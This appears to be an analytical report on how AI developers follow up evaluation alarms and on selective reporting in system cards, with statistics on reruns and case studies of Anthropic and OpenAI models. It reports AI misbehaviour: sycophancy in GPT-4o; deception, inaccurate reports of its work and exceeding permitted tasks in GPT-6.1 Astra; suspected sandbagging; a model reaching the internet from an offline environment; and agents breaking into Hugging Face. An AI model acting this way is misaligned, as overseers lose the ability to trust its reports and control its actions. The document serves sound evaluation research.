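| Average first result, given that it raised an alarm | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Average rerun | 1.9 | 0 |
| Chance that the rerun is smaller than the first result | 70% | 97.5% |

The first results look similar in the two cases, and the rerun usually gives a smaller result in both. A committee that treats any decline as a sign of a false alarm will therefore be wrong about most dangerous models. It can tell the two cases apart by whether the rerun result is closer to 1.9 or to zero.

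Because of this, the size of the second result is more useful than whether it passes. A rerun of 1.2 standard errors passes, since its one-sided p-value is 0.12. But that result is 1.6 times as likely from the dangerous model as from the harmless one, so it raises the chance of danger from 57% to 68%. A rerun of exactly zero would instead lower the chance to 18%. The 36% figure averages over all the reruns that pass, so a team that records only "passed" loses the difference between them.

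The rerun also gives a fairer estimate of the danger's size. Selection biases the first result upwards, and pooling it with the rerun keeps part of that bias. The team can use both results to judge whether a danger exists, but should estimate its size from the rerun alone.

### Reassuring results need the same checks

Faults in an evaluation can hide a real danger as well as raise a false alarm. A broken tool may stop a capable model from finishing a task, or a scoring program may count harmful answers as refusals. If staff look for faults only after alarms, they will remove the errors that make the model look dangerous and leave those that make it look safe. Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 had this weakness, because Anthropic followed up only with the staff who had answered yes.

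Reruns have the same effect. The table compares four procedures for one test from the invented suite, with independent errors each time.

| Procedure | Harmless model ends with an alarm | Dangerous model ends with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 5% | 60% |
| Rerun alarms only, and dismiss those that don't recur | 0.25% | 36% |
| Rerun clean results only, and count any alarm | 9.75% | 84% |
| Run every test twice, with a third run if the two disagree | 0.7% | 65% |

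Rerunning only the results that raise an alarm nearly eliminates false alarms, but it misses almost two-thirds of dangerous models. Applying the same follow-up to results that raise no alarm produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed dangerous models than a single run. It takes about twice as much testing, which is practical for an automated benchmark but not for a laboratory study with volunteers.

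A team that can't recheck everything can recheck the clean results closest to their cut-offs, those that matter most to the launch decision, and a random sample of the rest. The sample shouldn't be tiny. If two of twenty clean results are faulty, checking five at random has only a 45% chance of finding at least one. Where possible, the person reading the answers should not know whether the test raised an alarm.

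An unexpected fall in a dangerous ability should be investigated, as a rise of the same size probably would be. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on one group of biological tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi points out that one outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found some gains and some declines. OpenAI had also reported more signs that the model could recognise when it was being evaluated. thezvi suspects that the model held back, and complains that OpenAI showed too little curiosity about why scores fell. Differences between the tests could also explain the disagreement.

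The earlier GPT-6 Astra gives a second example. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in a hacking benchmark and added decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving its assigned task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the decoys in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in another simulation, which involved a software supply chain. Both findings can be true because they concern different behaviour. The first alone would have suggested that Astra was less prone to unauthorised attacks in general.

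### Mythos 5.1 and the influence campaigns

Four alarms from 2025 and 2026 show how developers follow up. One came from Anthropic's test of whether a model can run a covert political campaign on social media.

Anthropic defines two tiers of harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run such a campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

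In the test, a helpful-only version of the model runs a several-week campaign on simulated social media platforms. In one scenario it tries to depress turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate, and in the other it tries to inflame divisions within a country. The simulation bans accounts and limits how often they can post, so the model has to adapt. The model attempts each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels, and Anthropic reports the median score at the hardest level.

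| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Domestic polarisation (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

The scores for Mythos 5.1 fell within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the test seemed saturated, meaning the model scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer separate ability levels near the threshold. Also, because Claude simulated the campaign's targets, the test could not show whether real people would come to trust the model or keep their changed beliefs.

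Saturation is the weaker reason. A ceiling can't make a model look more capable than it was on the tasks it completed, though it does prevent anyone from measuring how far above the threshold the model is. Saturation would matter if models somewhat below Tier 2 also scored near the maximum. Older models scored well below this one, which suggests that the test still distinguished between them.

The simulated targets are a better reason for doubt, because Tier 2 depends partly on effects that only people can experience. But simulated users may be easier or harder to deceive than people, and if they are harder, a low score would be falsely reassuring. Anthropic would therefore need to discount a low score from this test just as much as a high one.

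Anthropic released the model with Tier 2 still unresolved. It said it was continuing to strengthen its protections and developing a more realistic test, but did not say when it would reach a conclusion. The delay poses less risk than the score suggests because the fully trained versions of the models refused the tasks. The remaining risk depends mainly on whether an attacker can get past that training.

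### Astra and the Critical cyber level

OpenAI faced a similar difficulty with Astra and acted before resolving it. On 7 August 2026 it announced that, based on tests over the previous few days and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

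OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also introduced isolated test environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use in which Astra acted through software. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

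The investigation over the next 25 days followed much of the procedure above. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so its staff built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

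OpenAI then sought a different kind of evidence through tests led by experts. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. These results are much harder to explain away than a benchmark score, because a working attack demonstrates the ability directly. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.

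OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations two days after the confirmation, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports, but limited its strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. One of its measures was how often the model refused disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, which rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra. That figure covers only the model's own refusals, and further filters and monitoring catch some of the remaining 8.5%. But the launch depended on this reassuring result, so it deserved the same investigation as the alarming one.

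### The GPT-4o update that testers disliked

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch. Its automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their responses with everyone else's, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", although others were more concerned with its tone and style. Staff discussed sycophancy as a risk, but no test in the release process measured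 it. The company launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The software developer Willison (2025) considers it OpenAI's biggest mistake to have let the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' impressions. The decision looks reasonable only if one counts the evidence instead of weighing it, since many favourable measurements stood against a vague complaint. If a sycophantic model passes a mathematics test as often as any other model, even fifty passes are no evidence about whether a model is sycophantic.

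The favourable A/B result may even have been evidence of a problem. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and its A/B tests also measured ratings of this kind, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on them. Suppose there was a 10% chance of a serious problem, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of updates with such a problem and 20% of those without. Their unease raises the chance to 25%. If sycophantic models get favourable A/B results 80% of the time and others 60%, the good result raises it further, to 31%.

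The numbers are invented, but they show why evidence of a different kind must be able to contradict the existing evidence. A targeted test would have helped far more than another favourable metric. Staff could have written a few hundred prompts in which users describe bad plans or false beliefs, and compared how often the old and new versions agreed with the user.

OpenAI also thinks the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. Tests of the individual changes therefore couldn't replace a test of the combined update. The company promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the metrics looked good.

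### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as The Wall Street Journal first reported. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, and that in some tests GPT-6.1 did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Mint adds that it relied on external tools when doing so was unsafe.

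The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task became hard. This improvement and the model's faults may have had a common cause, because a model that keeps working until it finishes a task has more chances to exceed its permissions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety involves trade-offs and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work. An equally weighted score could have let the improvement offset those failures, but OpenAI treated them as sufficient reason to cancel the debut.

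OpenAI already had a basis for the comparison. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users, the two areas in which GPT-6.1 fell short. The press accounts give no scores or pass marks, so outsiders can't tell how far short it fell or whether OpenAI set the standard before seeing the results.

OpenAI planned to investigate the cause, keep the same underlying model for later versions and train it further by rewarding the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet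 access. The pause followed a separate incident on 20 September, when a different model reached a public chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to be offline.

The later model still had some of the fault. In a system card passage quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate evaluation of this, called "Blocker Deception". So OpenAI withheld one model partly because it reported its work badly, then released the next with a regression in the same area. The second regression may have been much milder. Publishing both models' scores and the pass mark would show whether it was.

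### What turned an alarm into action

| Case | Did a preset threshold exist? | Did different kinds of evidence agree? | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, influence campaigns | Yes, and the score was in its range | Unknown, with no test on real people | Released the model and left the tier unresolved |
| Astra, cyber attacks | Yes, in words | Yes: benchmarks, fresh items and expert tests | Restricted work, confirmed the level, then released with limits |
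| GPT-4o, sycophancy | No | No: metrics were good and some testers uneasy | Released the update and withdrew it within days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, scope and honesty | A standard existed, but its details are not public | Several measures in the same area were bad | Cancelled the release |

A preset threshold was not enough by itself. Anthropic had one for influence campaigns and set the result aside, while OpenAI acted on Astra before it knew whether the model had crossed its threshold. Both companies started with similar evidence, a very high score on a test with known weaknesses, but OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as a reason for restrictions, while Anthropic treated "inconclusive" as a reason to develop a better test. OpenAI's follow-up was also easier, because experts can check an attack on a browser in days, whereas measuring lasting changes in people's beliefs takes longer and raises ethical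 problems.

Agreement between different kinds of evidence seems to have mattered more. It made the Astra verdict hard to dispute, and without it OpenAI was able to discount the testers of GPT-4o. But waiting for agreement is dangerous when most of the suite can't detect the problem, and one relevant warning should then outweigh any number of passes on tests that can't detect it.

The role of authority is harder to see from outside. The GPT-4o testers could express concern, but under OpenAI's process at the time, such concerns were not a reason to block a launch. By the time of GPT-6.1, the company had promised that deception could block a launch, and the cancellation is consistent with that promise. The accounts don't include who made the decision or whether anyone argued against it. The cost of delay doesn't explain the pattern either. OpenAI launched the modest GPT-4o update even though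 holding it back would have cost far less than cancelling a flagship model.

Other explanations are just as plausible. OpenAI's two decisive responses came after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, earlier that summer. Public and political scrutiny may have influenced those responses more than any rule did. Three of the four cases also involve OpenAI, so we can't distinguish a general pattern from changes in that company's habits.

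These cases are also limited to ones that became public. People know about the unease over GPT-4o because the update failed, and about GPT-6.1 because a newspaper reported its cancellation. Nobody outside the companies knows how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, or how many alarms staff dismissed without telling anyone. Even if these four cases were a random sample and all followed one pattern, they would be compatible with a pattern that holds only 47% of the time.

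These cases can't give error rates either, because we know whether the danger was real in only two of them. Users exposed the fault in GPT-4o, and Astra's working attacks confirmed its ability. Nobody has tested Mythos 5.1's campaigns on people, and the public never used GPT-6.1. Estimating how often developers dismiss real dangers would require a log of every alarm and later checks on random samples of both the dismissed alarms and the rest.

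## Reporting the whole suite and spotting selective emphasis

Most outsiders know about a developer's tests only through its system card. The card can mislead them even if every number in it is correct, because the developer chooses which results to include and which to stress. Selective emphasis means stressing some results and downplaying or omitting others because of how they came out.

### How forty unchanged measures can show progress

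Suppose a developer compares a new model with its predecessor on 40 independent measures, and performance hasn't changed on any of them. Each 95% confidence interval for the difference has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above zero and a 2.5% chance of lying entirely below it, so on average one measure will show a significant rise and another a significant fall. If the developer mentions only the rise in the model's card, they are reporting progress that did not occur. At least one such false rise will appear 64% of the time (1 − 0.975⁴⁰). If the standard error of each difference is 1 percentage point, the false rises will average 2.3 points.

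The interval printed beside such a gain is misleading too. A 95% interval misses the true value only 5% of the time if the developer decides to report it before seeing where it falls. When the developer decides afterwards, the relevant measure is the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value, counted as zero if none are reported. A developer that publishes all 40 intervals has a false coverage rate of 5%. If it publishes only the intervals that exclude zero, every published interval is wrong, because the true change is zero. The false coverage rate is then 87%, the probability that at least one of the 40 intervals excludes zero.

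Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli published a remedy in 2005, in which a developer that picks out *R* of *m* results gives the interval for each one a confidence level of 1 − 0.05 × *R*/*m* instead of 95%. For two results out of 40, the level is 99.75%, and the interval extends 3.02 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. A gain of 2.2 points with a standard error of 1 point then has an interval from −0.8 to 5.2 instead of 0.2 to 4.2. If the results are independent, this keeps the false coverage rate at or below 5%.

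The method encourages full reporting, since a developer that publishes all 40 results doesn't have to widen any interval. But it doesn't change the inflated estimate of 2.2 points, which only a fresh run can correct. To apply the method, an outside reader has to know how many results the developer looked at.

### What developers drop and change

Readers can't tell from the cards when a developer omits a test that has never appeared in one. They can more easily notice when a test from the last card is missing or the scoring method has changed. The table lists some recent cases of these changes, with the developer's reason for each.

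| Developer | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May omit trials of how much a model helps people do harm, for models that don't advance the frontier | The results are unlikely to change the risk assessment |
| Anthropic | Did not run the automated AI research tests on Mythos 5.1 | Recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many of them |
| Anthropic | Will retire the DNA screening test after Mythos 5.1 | The scores may not show whether the designs would work biologically |
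| Anthropic | Added two new scores to the RNA task | They separate recent models better |
| OpenAI | Dropped two tests of prompt injection before GPT-6 Astra | Recent models score close to the maximum |
| OpenAI | Updated some alignment tests after releasing GPT-6 Astra | None in the card's change log |

A score near the maximum is a better reason to drop a test of ability than a test of safety. An ability test that every new model passes can't show further progress, but a safety test with the same results can still reveal a decline. The tests that OpenAI dropped measured resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the model processes. If the next model scored 90% where recent ones had scored 99%, OpenAI would want to know. On OpenAI's current tests, resistance to these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Resistance to users who try to override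 higher-priority instructions is already 99.99%, so OpenAI could drop that test next.

The RNA task shows how to add new metrics while keeping the old ones. Before Mythos 5, Anthropic reported how well a model predicted the scores of all the test sequences and how good its best design was. It now also reports predictions for the top 5% of sequences and the median quality of all the designs. It still applies its benchmarks of notable capability to the original scores, so readers can compare Mythos 5.1 with older models. Anthropic has no benchmark for the new scores and uses them only for qualitative insight.

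Without such an overlap, a change of metric can outweigh any real change. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, gives the example of Google DeepMind's only AI research test at the time. The company first allowed one attempt and reported a score of about 0.15, then recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic had planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, but later allowed only one try. A model with a 10% chance of success per try would pass the task 65% of the time under the first rule and 10% under the second. By Opus 4.6, Anthropic was usually reporting the best of 30 runs.

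Changing the questions has a similar effect. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols into one with open-ended answers, to make it harder and more realistic. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), cites this as a change that can improve a test but that outsiders can't follow without good documentation.

### The choice of reference and the choice of words

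Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misalignment in its automated behavioural audit, but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. A system card that compared the model only with Mythos 5, its predecessor in the same product line, would have shown only the improvement without making any false statements.

The selection of questions can also handicap the older model. OpenAI built one set of safety tests from cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. It also used prompts designed to get past the safety training of earlier models, and notes that it therefore expects those models to refuse less often. Suppose two models each fail 100 of 1,000 prompts, with 20 failed by both, and each model fails the same prompts every time. On a test made from the old model's failures, the old model fails 100% of the prompts and the new one fails 20%. A test made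 from the new model's failures would show the reverse, although the two models are equally safe overall. Tests of this kind will overstate the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra may well be much safer.

The wording of a summary can favour some results even when the table reports all of them. OpenAI describes Astra as generally better than GPT-5.6 Sol on its tests with images, and dismisses a decline on hateful content as not statistically significant. Readers also need to know whether the improvements were significant, because checking only the declines biases a summary, just as rerunning only the tests that raise alarms biases a suite. Anthropic did something somewhat similar with a set of protein results. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 in two of five conditions, and Anthropic examined the models' reasoning before concluding that this did not indicate a loss of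 relevant ability. This check was sensible, but it was also needed for the gains.

A caveat can also disappear from one card to the next. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said its version of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. Stein-Perlman points out that Anthropic's Claude 4 report omitted this warning and simply listed the models as below the threshold. Someone who read only the newer report would have given the test more weight than Anthropic had one release earlier.

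### Telling a good reason from a convenient one

As models improve, old tests become too easy for them, so an honest developer will retire tests with very high scores. A developer that wanted to hide alarming scores would retire the same tests and could give the same reason, so the stated reason is weak evidence of the motive. The timing of the retirement, any overlap between the old and new tests, and the direction of the lost results are more informative.

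The retirement of the DNA test does well on all three. Anthropic had raised its doubts in earlier cards, announced the retirement in advance and still published the result. Mythos 5.1 scored poorly on the test, so dropping it removes a reassuring result. The decision not to run the AI research tests is harder to judge. Opus 4.6 had already passed most of their thresholds, so not running them removes results that looked alarming. Anthropic's reason is plausible, because the tests could no longer rule out the danger, but they were also the most concrete measures available to outsiders.

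OpenAI's change log lets readers see changes made after publication. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of the alignment tests and added Astra's scores on the new versions in an appendix. The same day, it added information about two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so it may have updated Astra's scores to make the three models comparable. It also corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark because of a configuration error. On 9 September, it had removed a chart from the section on how often the model reasons about how it will be graded, "to reduce confusion". Readers can't tell from the log whether the chart was confusing or unwelcome.

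When a developer drops several tests at once, readers can roughly check whether it chose them because of their results. Suppose half of a suite's measures got worse at the last release, and the developer then drops five measures that all got worse. If it had chosen them without regard to their results, the chance of this would be about 3% (0.5⁵). The check works better for tests of behaviour than for tests of dangerous ability, because developers also have honest reasons to retire the dangerous-ability tests with the highest scores.

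### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of selective disclosure comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that scores models by having users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site had let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4 and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for models that process images.

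To measure how much this could help, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap, and a company that published only the higher score would have gained several places by luck. If all 27 of Meta's versions had been identical and measured with the same precision, the highest score would have been about 22 points too high on average.

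In a second experiment, two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference in quality. A company may reasonably use private tests to choose its best version, and could remove the luck from the winning score by testing that version again on new votes. Singh and colleagues recommend a stricter rule, under which the leaderboard permanently publishes every score and limits how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

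Several of the authors work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and submits its own models. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies is simple enough for others to repeat. The leaderboard measures what users like, not danger, so the case isn't evidence that anyone has selected safety results this way. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the same problem could arise with safety results. It would arise if a developer tested many versions for harmful answers and published only the lowest rate.

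### Do the published results support the verdicts?

Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, argues that the companies' reports mostly don't support their claims of safety. His main complaint is that companies publish results without explaining how they support their conclusions or what would change those conclusions. On three of four biology tests, OpenAI's o3 matched or outscored human experts, and OpenAI described the fourth as approaching saturation. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats but had not reached that point, and it did not say which result would have shown that they had.

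He makes similar criticisms of the other two large developers. Google DeepMind supported its verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro with six multiple-choice tests of weapons knowledge and no human comparison. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but it had not ruled out that Opus 4 was dangerous, and a less capable model could be dangerous too.

He also thinks companies underestimate their models through poor elicitation, meaning that they fail to get the models to show their full ability. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. He doesn't think the model was dangerous, so in his view Meta's conclusion was correct but its reason for it was bad. Anthropic measured an older Claude model at 0.21 on part of an AI research benchmark where METR had obtained 0.51, though Anthropic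 cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

Stein-Perlman calls his examples of poor elicitation "cherry-picked" because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is. One commenter defended Anthropic's very high thresholds, arguing that current benchmarks don't require long memory or continual learning, so a high score means less than it seems. This is a fair defence of the thresholds, but it strengthens the complaint about the reports, because a company that gives its own tests little weight has to explain what else supports its verdict.

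Anthropic addresses part of the criticism in its later cards. For Mythos 5.1, it gives benchmarks for its automated biology tests and reasons for its verdict, but still doesn't say what would change that verdict.

A reader can also accept a verdict but reject the published case for it. One commentator agreed with Anthropic's verdicts on Claude Opus 4.5 but would have been much less sure from the system card alone. The commentator also relied on the model's similarity to earlier ones, METR's measurements and assumptions about how Anthropic had run its tests. Under Anthropic's rule for its staff survey, the model stayed below the AI research threshold if most staff thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most put its boost to their work below threefold. A model could therefore have stayed below the threshold even if a quarter of staff thought it could do the job, which would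 be strong evidence of a substantial risk. The commentator still thought Anthropic was probably evaluating its models better than its competitors were.

### What reporting standards ask for

STREAM has 28 criteria, which McCaslin and colleagues developed with feedback from 23 experts, including some at AI companies. A reviewer gives each criterion a full point, half a point or nothing. The first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers. Several criteria make selective emphasis harder within a single test:

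- The developer justifies its choice of summary statistic, such as the mean or the maximum, and gives the number of runs and the uncertainty.
- It reports results under important alternative conditions, such as weaker safeguards or different tools, or explains why it tested none.
- It states which scores would indicate danger or safety, and whether it set those ranges before running the test.
- It describes what evidence would overturn its conclusion and any notable internal disagreement.

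None of STREAM's criteria requires a developer to list every test it ran. A developer could run twenty biology tests, describe only the ten most reassuring in thorough detail, and still score very well. STREAM also assesses each report on its own, so it doesn't require developers to report what has changed since the last one. McCaslin and colleagues caution that the standard measures the quality of reporting, not whether the tests are good or the model is safe. If some details are too dangerous to publish, they allow the developer to show them to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

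*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that gathers published results and shows readers what is missing. It indicates whether a report gives the settings needed to repeat a test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score and whether different reports are comparable. The software covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so an outsider usually had nothing to check it against. Of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, 94 contained scores that differed by more than 5%. The field for a link to a pre-registered plan was filled in for 0.0% of benchmarks.

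The 5% flag doesn't account for sampling noise. Suppose a model answers 100 questions on a 200-question test consistently and has an even chance of getting each of the other 100 right. Two runs with identical settings would differ by more than 5 percentage points about 14% of the time. Reuel and colleagues set no pass mark and do not require developers to complete every field, because earlier reporting schemes that involved extra forms had little uptake. Their system can show that a published score lacks context, but it can't detect unpublished scores.

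A short inventory would fill the gap that both schemes leave. The developer would name every test it ran, mark each as reported, withheld, changed or dropped, and give a reason. For a dangerous test, a neutral label would be enough to show readers that a result exists.

### What the law requires

Legal duties focus more on risks than on complete lists of tests. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety chapter for models that pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a report on how they identified, analysed and reduced the risks before they put such a model on the market. The AI Office may therefore see more than the public does. But a report organised by risk can be thorough without listing every test, so the office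 may have to ask for the list.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model. Developers decide what to include in these summaries. Anthropic uses a single compliance framework for the California law and the EU code, but it publishes its system cards partly under its own policy, so a card may contain more than either the law or the code requires.

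### How an outside reader can check a card

The reader starts by listing the tests in the previous card and marking each one as unchanged, changed or missing in the new card, along with the developer's reason. They should take the older model's scores from the new card where possible. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because it changes its questions, graders and policies over time.

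Next, the reader counts how many results got better and how many got worse, using the same reference model throughout. Suppose the previous card reported 30 safety measures and the new one repeats 24 of them, of which 18 improved and six declined. If each measure were equally likely to improve or decline, independently of the others, a sign test would give 18 or more improvements a probability of 1.1%. The reader then assumes that all six missing measures declined. Under the same test, 18 or more improvements out of 30 would occur 18% of the time, which is unremarkable. The claim of general improvement therefore depends on the six missing results, so the reader asks the developer about them.

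Finally, the reader compares the summary with the detailed results. Anthropic credits Mythos 5.1 with "modest capability gains" over Mythos 5 and Opus 5 in chemistry and biology. Its comparisons with Mythos 5 include these:

| Measure | Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | Slightly lower (0.58 against 0.59) |
| RNA design, median score | Higher |
| RNA prediction, all sequences | About the same |
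| RNA prediction, top 5% of sequences, with earlier attempts supplied | Lower |
| Viral protein task, by reasoning alone | Higher |
| Viral protein task, with a standard protein model | About the same |
| Biology experts who had tested both models | Equal or lower |
| Two of the three chemistry experts | Equal |

Two of the eight comparisons show a gain, so "about the same as Mythos 5" would describe them better. The summary slightly overstates a dangerous ability, which is safer than understating it. Anthropic's summary also includes unwelcome findings, such as more frequent bad responses to single harmful requests and less honesty under pressure. OpenAI likewise listed a decline in how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning among the seven main points of its card. A reader who checks only for hidden bad news would miss the mismatch on biology and give neither company credit for what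 it disclosed.
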